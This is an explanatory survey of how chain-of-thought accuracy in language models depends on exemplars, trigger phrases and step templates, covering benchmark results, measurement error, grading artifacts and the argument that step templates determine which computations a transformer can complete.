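# How chain-of-thought accuracy depends on the choice of exemplars and step template, and how well language models choose a template themselves

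## What exemplars, trigger phrases and step templates are

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The user adds to the prompt a few solved problems to imitate (exemplars), a general phrase such as "Let's think step by step" (a trigger phrase), or an instruction on what to write at each step (a step template). The same model can score very differently on the same questions depending on which of these the user adds and how. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether spelling out the steps produces better answers than leaving them to the model.

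### How a model writes a chain of thought

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. In the notation of *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the input at step *t* is *q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, which is the question *q* followed by all the output so far, and the next token is *o*ₜ. The process ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches its length limit. The model generates its reasoning and its answer in this same way. Once it has written a line such as "23 − 20 = 3", that line is part of the input for everything that follows, so the model can use the 3 without working it out again.

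Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called such a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language a "chain of thought". They elicited it with exemplars, which are solved problems placed in the prompt before the new one. Prompting with a handful of exemplars is called "few-shot" prompting, and it does not change the model's weights. Exemplars at the time usually contained only a question and its answer, and Wei, Wang and colleagues added written reasoning between the two. They wrote eight exemplars by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests.

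"Zero-shot" chain of thought uses no exemplars. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) appended "Let's think step by step" to the question, and the model continued from there. Because no exemplar had shown how an answer should look, the paper ran the model again on the question, its own reasoning and a lead-in such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Chain of thought, with or without exemplars, raised the scores of the largest models of 2022 by wide margins on multi-step arithmetic.

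Newer models often need no trigger phrase. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tested the frontier models of January 2025 and left the phrase out for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 series and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had trained them to think step by step. This training makes the models reason in writing but leaves open what they write at each step.

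### One problem, three prompts

Wei and colleagues use a word problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. In their illustration, a model that had seen only a bare question-and-answer exemplar gave the wrong answer, 27. The table shows three richer prompts for the same problem and the kind of text each tends to produce. The exemplar is a shortened version of theirs, and the step template is made up for this comparison.

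| Added to the prompt | What a model might write | What the addition controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exemplar:** Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. Two cans hold 6 balls; 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. | It had 23 and used 20, leaving 3. With 6 more, 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. | Style, length and closing line; the content of the steps only by implication |
| **Trigger phrase:** Let's think step by step. | The same, or 23 + 6 = 29 and 29 − 20 = 9, or a single equation | That some reasoning comes before the answer |
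| **Step template:** Write the starting number of apples. After each event, write the event and the new number. Answer with the last number. | Start: 23. Used 20: 3. Bought 6: 9. Answer: 9. | What every step works out and records |

Roger's solution contains no subtraction and only one purchase, so the model has to generalize beyond the arithmetic it shows. Replacing the Roger exemplar with another changes the wording, the kind of problem, the length of the reasoning and the implied step template all at once, so any of these could cause a shift in accuracy.

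An explicit step template isolates one of these. It can also be correct and still unhelpful. Suppose the instruction were to write "in" or "out" for each event and then give the total. Every line would be true, but none would hold a number, and all the arithmetic would fall to the end. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works*, built contrasts of this kind for nine simple tasks. In one, parity check, the model receives a list of letters and must determine whether a given letter occurs an even number of times. They wrote four prompts for it:

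- the bare question;
- the question with "Think step by step";
- a template that starts a count at zero, raises it at each match and writes down the current count;
- a template that writes yes or no for each letter and then decides whether the total is even.

A person could follow either template to the right answer, but with the yes-or-no template, the model still has to count the yeses in the last step.

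In *Supervised Chain of Thought*, Zhang and Ding (2024) call chain of thought "supervised" when a person supplies the template and "unsupervised" when the model comes up with its own. In machine learning, these terms usually describe how a model is trained, but here they describe only the prompt. "Supplied" and "self-chosen" are plainer names.

### What else goes by the name of template

A reasoning strategy is a general way of approaching a problem, and several step templates may carry it out. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) compared four strategies on logic puzzles, including some in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. In supposition following, the solver makes an assumption, such as that character A is truthful, traces its consequences, and tries the alternative if they lead to a contradiction. Chain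 construction works from the statements through intermediate deductions to a conclusion. The compound strategy repeatedly derives intermediate conclusions from several relationships and combines them. Concatenation merges two or more statements into one that has the implications of each.

They tried three ways of putting a strategy into a prompt: a definition alone, a definition with fill-in-the-blank sentences for the model to complete, and a definition with a list of abstract steps. All three describe the same strategy, but only the fill-in sentences specify what each line should contain. After reading a few outputs, they kept the abstract steps, which steered the models best. Their experiments therefore compare strategies and leave much of the step template to the model.

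Surface formatting is a separate matter. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied colons, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options without changing the meaning, and their term "prompt template" includes such choices. Asking for the answer in JSON, a notation that programs can read, is also surface formatting. The "prompt templates" in *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) are mostly surface formatting too. They require the model to open each step with "Step" and a number and to close with a fixed answer line, but they do not prescribe what each step contains. The prompts for math problems do, however, confine each step to a single line, which limits how much it can hold.

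The chat template is separate from exemplars, trigger phrases and step templates. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template inserts the markers that show where the user's message starts and where the reply should begin. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers. In lm-evaluation-harness, a common testing tool, the prompt format lays out the question and choices, and the chat template wraps the result in the conversation structure, according to the tool's *chat templates* documentation.

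Published prompts mix these layers. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), the prompt for reasoning models combines a trigger phrase, an instruction to put the final answer in a box and a chat template that opens the model's thinking section, but it has no step template. Kojima and colleagues use "template" for the frame that holds the question and the trigger phrase, while Liu and colleagues use it for the whole wrapper around a question. In Liu and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from 2024, averaged 38.2% across five math benchmarks with no wrapper, 26.5% with the wrapper associated with its own model family and 0.0% with the one from DeepSeek-R1. None of those prompts specified what a reasoning step should contain, so a paper can report a large "template effect" that is not evidence about step templates.

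### Three meanings of "optimal", and one of "heuristic"

Whether a model picks the optimal template depends on what "optimal" means. Zhang, Cao and colleagues use it for the template a researcher judges best. For each task they supplied one template as optimal and another as suboptimal, assuming that the optimal one was known. Their reasons are sensible and come from the structure of the tasks, but the choice is still a judgement. For parity check, Zhang and Ding's example of correct supervision is a template that writes "even" or "odd" after each word, whereas the later prompt labelled optimal keeps a numerical count. Unless the two templates perform equally well, at most one of them can be the best.

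The best fixed template for a task is the one that scores highest, among those tested, when the model uses it on every problem. It therefore depends on which templates the researchers included. Choosing it on the same problems used to score it also slightly inflates its score.

A per-problem oracle counts a problem as solved if any of the tested templates solved it, which is the same as choosing perfectly with hindsight. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues report such a score for their strategy prompts. Suppose template A solves problems 1 to 6 out of ten and template B solves problems 4 to 8. The best fixed template is A, at 60%, while the oracle scores 80%. A researcher who had judged B to be the right method would report 50% as the optimal result.

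Part of any oracle score can be luck. If four templates each had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, and none suited any problem better than another, at least one would still succeed on about 94% of the problems (1 − 0.5⁴). The gap between the oracle and the best fixed template is therefore only an upper limit on what better choice could gain. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used a measure closely related to the oracle score, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *N* guesses, without varying the prompt.

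A model selects a template by heuristic when it relies on learned cues without comparing alternatives. For example, the words "how many" in a question might prompt a running count because counts often followed those words in the training text. Selection by comparison would mean drafting two or more templates, weighing or trying them, and keeping the better one. Zhang and Ding describe the process as models finding templates "using heuristics", but a correct template in the output could have come from either method.

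### Accuracy and its margin of error

Accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the final answer is right. A program usually marks the answers, sometimes by odd rules. The program Kojima and colleagues used took the first number in the answer, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. A right answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which Google's LaMDA 137B had reached the correct answer, and found that two had done so by coincidence.

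Those 50 came from GSM8K, the test used most often in this literature. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released it in 2021. It consists of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Vendrow and colleagues put the accuracy of frontier models at about 95% in early 2025. They also found errors in roughly 5% of the problems, while the test's creators had expected fewer than 2%. A better prompt can therefore raise scores very little, except on older or smaller models.

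Accuracy also depends on sampling temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 would have about 91% and 9% at 0.6, the setting Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues used. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token ("greedy decoding"), so in principle the same prompt always gives the same output. Cobbe and colleagues used 0 for a single guess and 0.7 for a hundred, because identical guesses would add nothing.

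Even a repeatable score is an estimate, because a different draw of problems would have given a different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for right-or-wrong marking as

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of problems. At 80% accuracy it comes to 5.7 percentage points with 50 problems and 1.1 points with GSM8K's 1,319. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so 80% on 50 problems is compatible with anything from about 69% to 91%. Samples of 50 do occur in this field: Zhang, Cao and colleagues used 50 instances per score in their tests of GPT-4o, and 1,000 in those of the smaller GPT-4o mini. The formula also breaks down at the extremes. For 50 right out of 50 it gives an error of zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 94% would manage that nearly one time in twenty.

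The difference between two prompts' accuracies includes the noise in both. With 50 problems each and accuracies near 80%, the standard error of the difference is 8 points if the scores are independent, so the gap has to reach about 16 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. But when both prompts are tested on the same problems, the same ones are usually hard for both, so Miller recommends analyzing the difference problem by problem. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the standard error from 8 points to 5.7. Sampling several answers to each problem also helps, but it averages out only the randomness of sampling, not the luck of which problems are in the test. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior under study and can even increase the variation between problems.

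Sclar and colleagues define the spread as the accuracy of the best prompt tested minus that of the worst. Chance alone produces some spread, and the amount grows with the number of prompts. If ten prompts each had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the average spread would be about 17 points on 50 problems and between 3 and 4 points on the GSM8K test set.

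## How far accuracy moves when the examples or wording change

Rewriting a prompt can change a model's score on the same problems by anywhere from a fraction of a point to more than 50 points. The classic measurements come from models from 2022, and nobody seriously disputes them. Researchers disagree about how much of the change reflects better or worse reasoning and how much comes from small samples and grading errors.

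### Who writes the exemplars, and in what order

Wei and colleagues ran their robustness tests on LaMDA 137B, a Google model that is very weak by today's standards. One co-author, annotator A, wrote the reasoning in the original eight exemplars. Annotators B and C wrote their own reasoning for the same eight questions, and A also wrote a terser version. The team also drew three random sets of eight from the GSM8K training problems, whose solutions came from crowd workers. Each score is an average over five random orders of the exemplars. SVAMP and MAWPS are two other collections of arithmetic word problems.

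| Exemplars (LaMDA 137B, accuracy in %) | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 |
| Annotator A | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 |
| Annotator B | 15.5 | 35.2 | 58.2 |
| Annotator C | 17.6 | 37.5 | 60.1 |
| Annotator A, concise | 11.1 | 38.7 | 59.6 |
| Three random GSM8K sets | 12.6, 12.7, 12.6 | 32.8, 34.8, 35.6 | 53.9, 60.9, 54.2 |

Every set of exemplars with written reasoning scored higher than the exemplars without it. Among the seven sets with reasoning, scores on GSM8K differed by up to 6.5 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. No style was best on every benchmark, and the concise exemplars came last on GSM8K but first on SVAMP.

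Order usually mattered less. On GSM8K, the standard deviation across the five orders never exceeded 1 point, although it reached 4.7 points for one of the random sets on MAWPS. The exception was a coin-flip task, where the model reads who flipped a coin and who didn't, then says whether it is still heads up. A's exemplars scored 99.6%, B's 77.5% and C's 71.4%, and for C's the standard deviation across orders was 11.1 points. Wei and colleagues suspect that several exemplars in a row with the same answer bias the model towards that answer. When they tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two co-authors failed to write exemplars that worked, but the model solved the task perfectly with exemplars written by a third.

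Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, found a larger effect of order on GSM8K. They shuffled Wei and colleagues' eight exemplars ten times, and the worst order scored 59.8%, compared with what they call the reported average of 63.1%. But 63.1% is the score of code-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, with a single order, because Wei and colleagues averaged over orders only for LaMDA. Chance could also produce much of the 3.3-point gap. If order made no difference and the errors were independent, the lowest of ten scores would still fall about 2 points below the true accuracy.

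The number of exemplars had a clearer effect than the choice of exemplars in Kojima and colleagues' tests of text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from 2022. On MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 78.7% with only a trigger phrase to 84.8% with two exemplars and 93.0% with eight. With four exemplars, accuracy was 89.2% for one set and 90.5% for another, a difference within the noise. On GSM8K, accuracy was 40.7% with only the trigger phrase, 41.3% with two exemplars and 48.7% with eight.

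### Trigger phrases and borrowed exemplars

Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith with the same model. They classed the phrases as instructive (encouraging reasoning), misleading (discouraging or misdirecting it) or irrelevant. With no phrase, the model scored 17.7%.

| Class | Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| | First, | 77.3 |
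| | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| | Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| | Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8 |
| | Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| | Let's think | 57.5 |
| | Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7 |
| | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
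| | Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7 |
| | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |
| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| | Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

The gap between the classes and the 33-point spread among the instructive phrases are both far too large to be noise. The ranking at the top is much less certain. With 600 problems and accuracies near 75%, six equally good phrases would differ by about 4.5 points on average from best to worst if their errors were independent, and the top six here span 8.4. The famous phrase's 1.4-point lead over the single word "First," is too small to treat as a real difference.

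In another test, Kojima and colleagues took exemplars from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and used them on arithmetic. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy was 31.9% with the borrowed exemplars, compared with 22.4% for the bare question, 33.5% for the trigger phrase without exemplars, and 39.0% with AQuA's usual exemplars. On MultiArith, which asks for a number, accuracy was 27.0% with the borrowed exemplars, far below the 78.7% for the trigger phrase without exemplars. Kojima and colleagues took the contrast between the two datasets as a sign that models mostly pick up the answer format from exemplars. Experiments with invalid reasoning in the exemplars tested this idea more directly.

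### Choosing exemplars on purpose

If exemplars matter this much, a good rule for choosing them should beat a random draw. One rule is to choose the exemplars whose questions are most similar to the new question. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with related meanings get similar lists, and the prompt includes the exemplars whose lists are closest to the new question's.

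Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, found that choosing exemplars similar to the question can work worse than choosing them at random when the model writes the exemplars' reasoning itself. With only a trigger phrase, text-davinci-002 got 128 of the 600 MultiArith problems wrong. It still failed on 25.8% of those 128 with random exemplars, and on 46.9% with similar ones. One question asked how long a chef needed to cook the rest of his potatoes. The similar exemplars were also about chefs and potatoes, and all of them wrongly calculated the time for the whole batch, so the model repeated the mistake.

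The proposed remedy, Auto-CoT, chooses a diverse set of questions. It sorts the questions into clusters (usually eight), takes one near the center of each, and has the model write the reasoning after "Let's think step by step". It skips questions longer than 60 tokens and solutions longer than five steps, because the model's reasoning is more often wrong in these cases. Mistakes tend to fall in particular clusters, so taking one question from each limits how many mistakes get into the prompt.

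*Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) introduced selection by number of steps. Its exemplars were the eight training problems with the longest written solutions. On GSM8K, these solutions averaged nine steps, compared with 2.8 for random exemplars and 3.4 for Wei and colleagues' hand-written ones. The table compares these rules with random choice on text-davinci-002.

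| Selection rule | Test | Random (%) | Selected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, model-written reasoning | MultiArith | 86.2 | 82.8 |
| Similar questions, human-written reasoning | GSM8K | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Similar questions, human-written reasoning | AQuA | 36.2 | 39.7 |
| Diverse questions, model-written reasoning | MultiArith | 86.2 | 92.0 |
| Most steps, human-written reasoning | GSM8K | 49.7 | 55.4 |
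| Most steps, human-written reasoning | MathQA | 34.8 | 36.0 |

Fu and colleagues report gains of up to 18 points, but that figure compares their exemplars on MathQA with the hand-written set, which came from a different kind of problem. Against random MathQA exemplars, the gain with the same model, code-davinci-002, was 6.8 points. The GSM8K result is more reliable, with a gain over random choice of about 6 points, or roughly three standard errors, for both models. Prompt length doesn't seem to fully explain the gain. On 200 validation problems, eight nine-step exemplars scored 58.5% and 24 three-step exemplars, with the same total number of steps, scored 51%. But eight exemplars chosen for length alone scored 57%, only three fewer correct answers than the nine-step exemplars.

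It is less clear which problems benefit from complex exemplars. Shum and colleagues found that nine-step exemplars helped on long GSM8K problems and hurt on short ones, and that a mixture of complexities beat all-complex exemplars. They call this mixture "diversity", which differs from Auto-CoT's variety of topics. Fu and colleagues' text contradicts their chart caption. The text reports clearer gains on short problems, while the caption describes the pattern Shum and colleagues found on GSM8K. Shum and colleagues add a fourth sensitivity, writing style, but their evidence is the gap between annotators in Wei and colleagues' coin-flip test.

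Active-Prompt, a method from 2023, chooses exemplars by the model's uncertainty. The model answers each candidate question several times, and people write solutions for the questions on which its answers disagree most. Shum and colleagues' method, Automate-CoT, has the model write many solutions, discards those with wrong answers, and uses reinforcement learning on 100 labeled problems to learn which combination of exemplars works best. On GSM8K, it raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 63.1% with the hand-written exemplars to 67.6%. Across eleven tasks, the average gain was 2.7 points. Sets of exemplars drawn at random from the same pool varied a lot in accuracy, but on GSM8K even their average beat the hand-written set.

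### What later models show

Later models can take far more exemplars. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models from 2024 and 2025 up to 128 exemplars with written reasoning. As the number grew, accuracy became erratic for models without a built-in thinking phase, and Llama 3.3 70B got worse at math. Models trained to reason improved. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% with 16 exemplars to 73.1% with 128.

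Averaged over five models, the exemplars most similar to the question did worse than the least similar ones on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, though they did better on sorting bank customers' queries. Faulty model-written reasoning can't be the main cause, because the math exemplars came with the dataset's own solutions. Chung and colleagues argue that questions that look alike can need different procedures. Adding exemplars also didn't average out the effect of their order on reasoning tasks. Across five random orders, the standard deviation of accuracy on these tasks grew as the prompt got longer, while it stayed low on classification tasks.

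Rewording the instruction had little effect in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer. Another assigned the role of an expert instructor and told the model to identify premises and conclusions, then eliminate each wrong option with a reason. A third demanded only a single letter, though the models could still think before replying. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Those scores left little room for improvement, but the scores of two much smaller models, which were between 56% and 64%, also changed by no more than 1.5 points. The only significant effect on this question set was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on the logical reasoning questions with the expert instructor prompt.

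Frontier models of 2025 were similarly steady across wordings in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), a test on medical images and records. Agreement between the answers to different wordings was measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A model that is consistently wrong can still have a high kappa. With several patient histories, Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.964 and GPT-5 0.947. Two weaker open models, LLaVA 1.5 and Janus-Pro, had 0.391 and 0.046 in a different setting that isn't directly comparable.

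Some rewordings still change small models' accuracy substantially. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, moved the task instruction away from the text it applied to. On AG News, which asks for the topic of a short news item, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6%. All five models in the main test lost accuracy on both short classification tasks, by 6 to 47 points. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points. Across ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, size did not reliably predict how much accuracy varied between prompt versions. None of these tests includes a model released in 2026, so the nearest evidence for current frontier models is the steady accuracy of the 2025 models.

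### How much of the spread is real

Ku's results include a false effect from a small sample. On a single 77-question exam, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.010), but on the 1,037 questions the same model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%. With eight models tested, one such result is not very surprising.

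Trying many prompts and reporting the best one inflates scores in the same way. If ten prompts all had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score among them would on average be about 9 points too high on 50 problems and a little under 2 points too high on GSM8K. Fu and colleagues found that replacing "Q:" with "Question:" added 4 points on their 200 validation problems, a net change of eight problems. They did at least tune on separate problems before running the test set, as did Shum and colleagues.

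Bad marking can produce much larger errors. Kojima and colleagues scored StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, with two different lead-ins for extracting the answer. With their task-specific lead-in, accuracy was 12.7% for the bare question and 54.8% with the trigger phrase, so chain of thought appeared to add 42 points. With the plain lead-in "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%, and the gain disappeared. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% almost certainly reflects answers in the wrong format.

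Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own scoring program, which accounted for almost all of an apparent 65-point loss in accuracy. They had asked five small models to think step by step about multiple-choice science questions and put the letter of the answer on the last line. The program accepted an answer only if the output, or its last line, began with the right letter, but the models often wrote the letter inside a sentence. Measured this way, average accuracy fell from 79.6% without chain of thought to 14.2% with it, below the 25% expected from guessing. When they searched the same outputs for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy was 75.5%. When they had the models add a single letter to the end of their finished reasoning, it was 80.8%.

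Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that, in general, faulty marking explains much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks, with twelve rewordings each, and compared rigid scoring with a second language model judging whether each answer was right. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (They also report a range of 17 points with the judge, which can't be right, since twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. A range of 1.7 would fit.) The rankings of the four open models were also far more consistent across prompts with the judge.

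This comparison isolates the effect of marking less well than Karmakar and Chatterjee's does. On multiple-choice tests, Hua and colleagues' rigid method picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading any written answer. Switching to the judge therefore changes the task from rating options to writing an answer, as well as changing the marking. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rigid method did read the written answers, using software that recognizes equivalent expressions. It was about as stable as the judge there, so a careful parser can be sufficient.

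Answers to individual problems can also change a lot with the wording, even when average accuracy is steady. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve wordings. For 27% of the questions overall, the answer was right under some wordings and wrong under others. The share was 32% for GPT-4.1-mini on MATH and 48% for Gemma-2 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Hua and colleagues take the high overall agreement as evidence that wording hardly matters. That is fair for average accuracy, but the models still solved somewhat different problems with each prompt.

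Two studies got very different results for the same 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 57 points, the largest spread of all. In Ku's test, its accuracy varied by 1.3 points. The studies used different questions and prompts, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Karmakar and Chatterjee allowed only 32 tokens for an answer in these runs. A model that reasons at length before answering can rarely finish within that limit.

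Scoring errors don't explain all the differences in accuracy. Hua and colleagues reworded instructions and changed answer formats without changing the task, but they did not swap the exemplars or replace "Let's think step by step" with a phrase that discourages reasoning. Accuracy differed between Wei and colleagues' annotators and between Kojima and colleagues' classes of phrases even though the extraction method stayed the same, so those findings still hold, at least for 2022 models.

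### What a benchmark report has to state

Three papers give GSM8K scores for code-davinci-002 with hand-written exemplars in the style of Wei and colleagues' original set: 63.1% in Wei and colleagues' own paper, 61.0% in Fu and colleagues' and 59.4% in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues'. Fu and colleagues added a trigger phrase to the exemplars, but otherwise the set-ups were nominally the same. The 3.7-point range is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this field announce. Readers can interpret such a score only if the report states:

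- the exact model version, the date of the run and whether the thinking mode was on;
- the full prompt, word for word, with the exemplars in order and the instruction in its actual position;
- the temperature, the token limit and the number of answers sampled per problem;
- the rule that turned the model's text into a marked answer;
- the number of problems and the standard error;
- how many prompts the researchers tried, and on which problems they chose among them.

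Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend keeping the raw outputs too, because these let them find and fix their scoring fault. They also recommend reporting accuracy with its spread over a fixed set of prompts. Sclar and colleagues had already argued that a score from a single format can misrepresent a model, and their tool FormatSpread estimates the range of scores over a sample of plausible formats. Yet Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues noted in *POSIX* (2024) that the announcements of the most widely used models often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity.

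A company that will deploy one carefully tuned prompt needs to know that prompt's accuracy on new problems. Someone comparing models needs the average and range of accuracy over several prompts, since a single prompt may happen to suit one model.

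## The view that the step template determines what the model can compute

Zhang and Ding, as well as Zhang, Cao and colleagues, argue that the step template matters so much because it determines which calculations a model can complete. They reason that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, can do only a limited amount of calculation before it has to produce the next token. To calculate further, it must write down intermediate results, and the template determines which ones. If they are right, a badly chosen template can prevent even a capable model from reaching the correct answer.

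### From layers to algorithms

A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state (a long list of numbers) for every token, using the previous layer's hidden states for that token and the tokens before it. A model with 32 layers therefore does 32 rounds of calculation before it produces the next token, whether the problem contains five items or five thousand. A longer input increases the amount of parallel calculation in each round, but not the number of rounds.

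Recurrent networks, an older design, don't have this limit. They update a single hidden state after every item, so they make *n* successive updates for *n* items. Zhang and Ding illustrate the difference with chess. Whether the tenth move is legal depends on the position after nine moves, which depends on the position after eight. A recurrent network can update the position move by move, but a transformer that has to answer immediately has only its fixed number of rounds, and memorizing the outcome of every possible sequence of moves would take an impossible amount of storage.

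Writing gets around the limit. Once the model has written out the position after nine moves, that text is part of its input, and the whole stack of layers is available again for the tenth. Both papers describe the cycle as

*h*ₜ → (*o*₁, …, *o*ₖ) → *h*ₜ₊₁,

where *h*ₜ is the hidden state at step *t* and *o*₁ to *o*ₖ are the tokens of one written step. The more steps the model writes, the more operations it can do in sequence.

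Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a precise version of this view. They showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and *T* written steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of *T* gates can solve. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. They also trained small transformers on tasks that seem to require long sequences of operations, such as combining a series of permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but needed many layers or failed when they didn't.

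A hidden state can hold far more than a short line of text. In a chess game, it might include the location of every piece, whose turn it is and how many pieces each player has lost. A written step records only part of this, and the template determines which part. The next step can build on the position if it has been recorded, but if the steps record only the number of pieces left, the model has to reconstruct the position from the full list of moves every time, which is the long calculation it can't do in one go.

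Choosing a template therefore amounts to choosing an algorithm. Depth-first search follows one path to its end before trying another, while breadth-first search advances along all paths together, so they need to record different information at each step. Li and colleagues' proof shows that a suitable series of steps exists, but not that a model will find it. Zhang and Ding compare this to the difference between knowing that some program could solve a problem and finding that program.

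### Two search spaces

Zhang and Ding divide solving a problem into two searches. One is through the prompt space, which contains all the step templates the model could use, and the other is through the answer space, which contains all the answers it could give.

To estimate the size of the prompt space, they suppose that the hidden state holds *n* bits of information and that one written step records *s* of them. The number of possible templates is then the number of ways to choose *s* bits from *n*:

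C(*n*, *s*) = *n*! / (*s*! (*n* − *s*)!).

If a hidden state holds 20 bits and each step records 5 of them, there are 15,504 possible templates. The hidden states of real models hold much more than 20 bits, so the number of templates would be far larger. Both papers add, however, that models use learned heuristics to narrow the search.

The paper measures the answer space as the number of correct answers divided by the number of possible answers, given a template. If the task is to find a series of chess moves that ends the game, the possible answers are all series of moves, and only a tiny share of them are legal and lead to an end. The model can work out a valid move at every step with a template that records the position, but with one that records whose turn it is, it would pick moves more or less at random and succeed only by luck.

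Zhang and Ding use this division to criticize two popular extensions of chain of thought. In Tree of Thoughts, the model explores several continuations at each step. In Graph of Thoughts, it also goes back to partial answers and revises them. Zhang and Ding argue that both methods search the answer space more thoroughly but leave the template to the model, so the extra searching may not fix a solution whose steps already record the wrong information.

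### Parity on a five-letter list

The parity task makes the argument easy to check by hand. Suppose the list is a, b, a, a, b, and the model must determine whether the number of a's is even. The table shows what the model would write after each letter with the two recommended templates and with the yes-or-no template, which both papers use as the poor alternative.

| Template | a | b | a | a | b | Left for the last step |
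|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running count of a's | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Decide whether 3 is even |
| Running "even" or "odd" | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | Repeat the last word |
| Is this letter an a? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | Count the yeses and decide whether the total is even |

Each entry in the running count depends only on the previous entry and the current letter, so the four-hundredth step is hardly more difficult than the fourth. The yes-or-no entries are even easier to write, but they don't keep a total, so with 500 letters the model would have to count hundreds of yeses in the last step.

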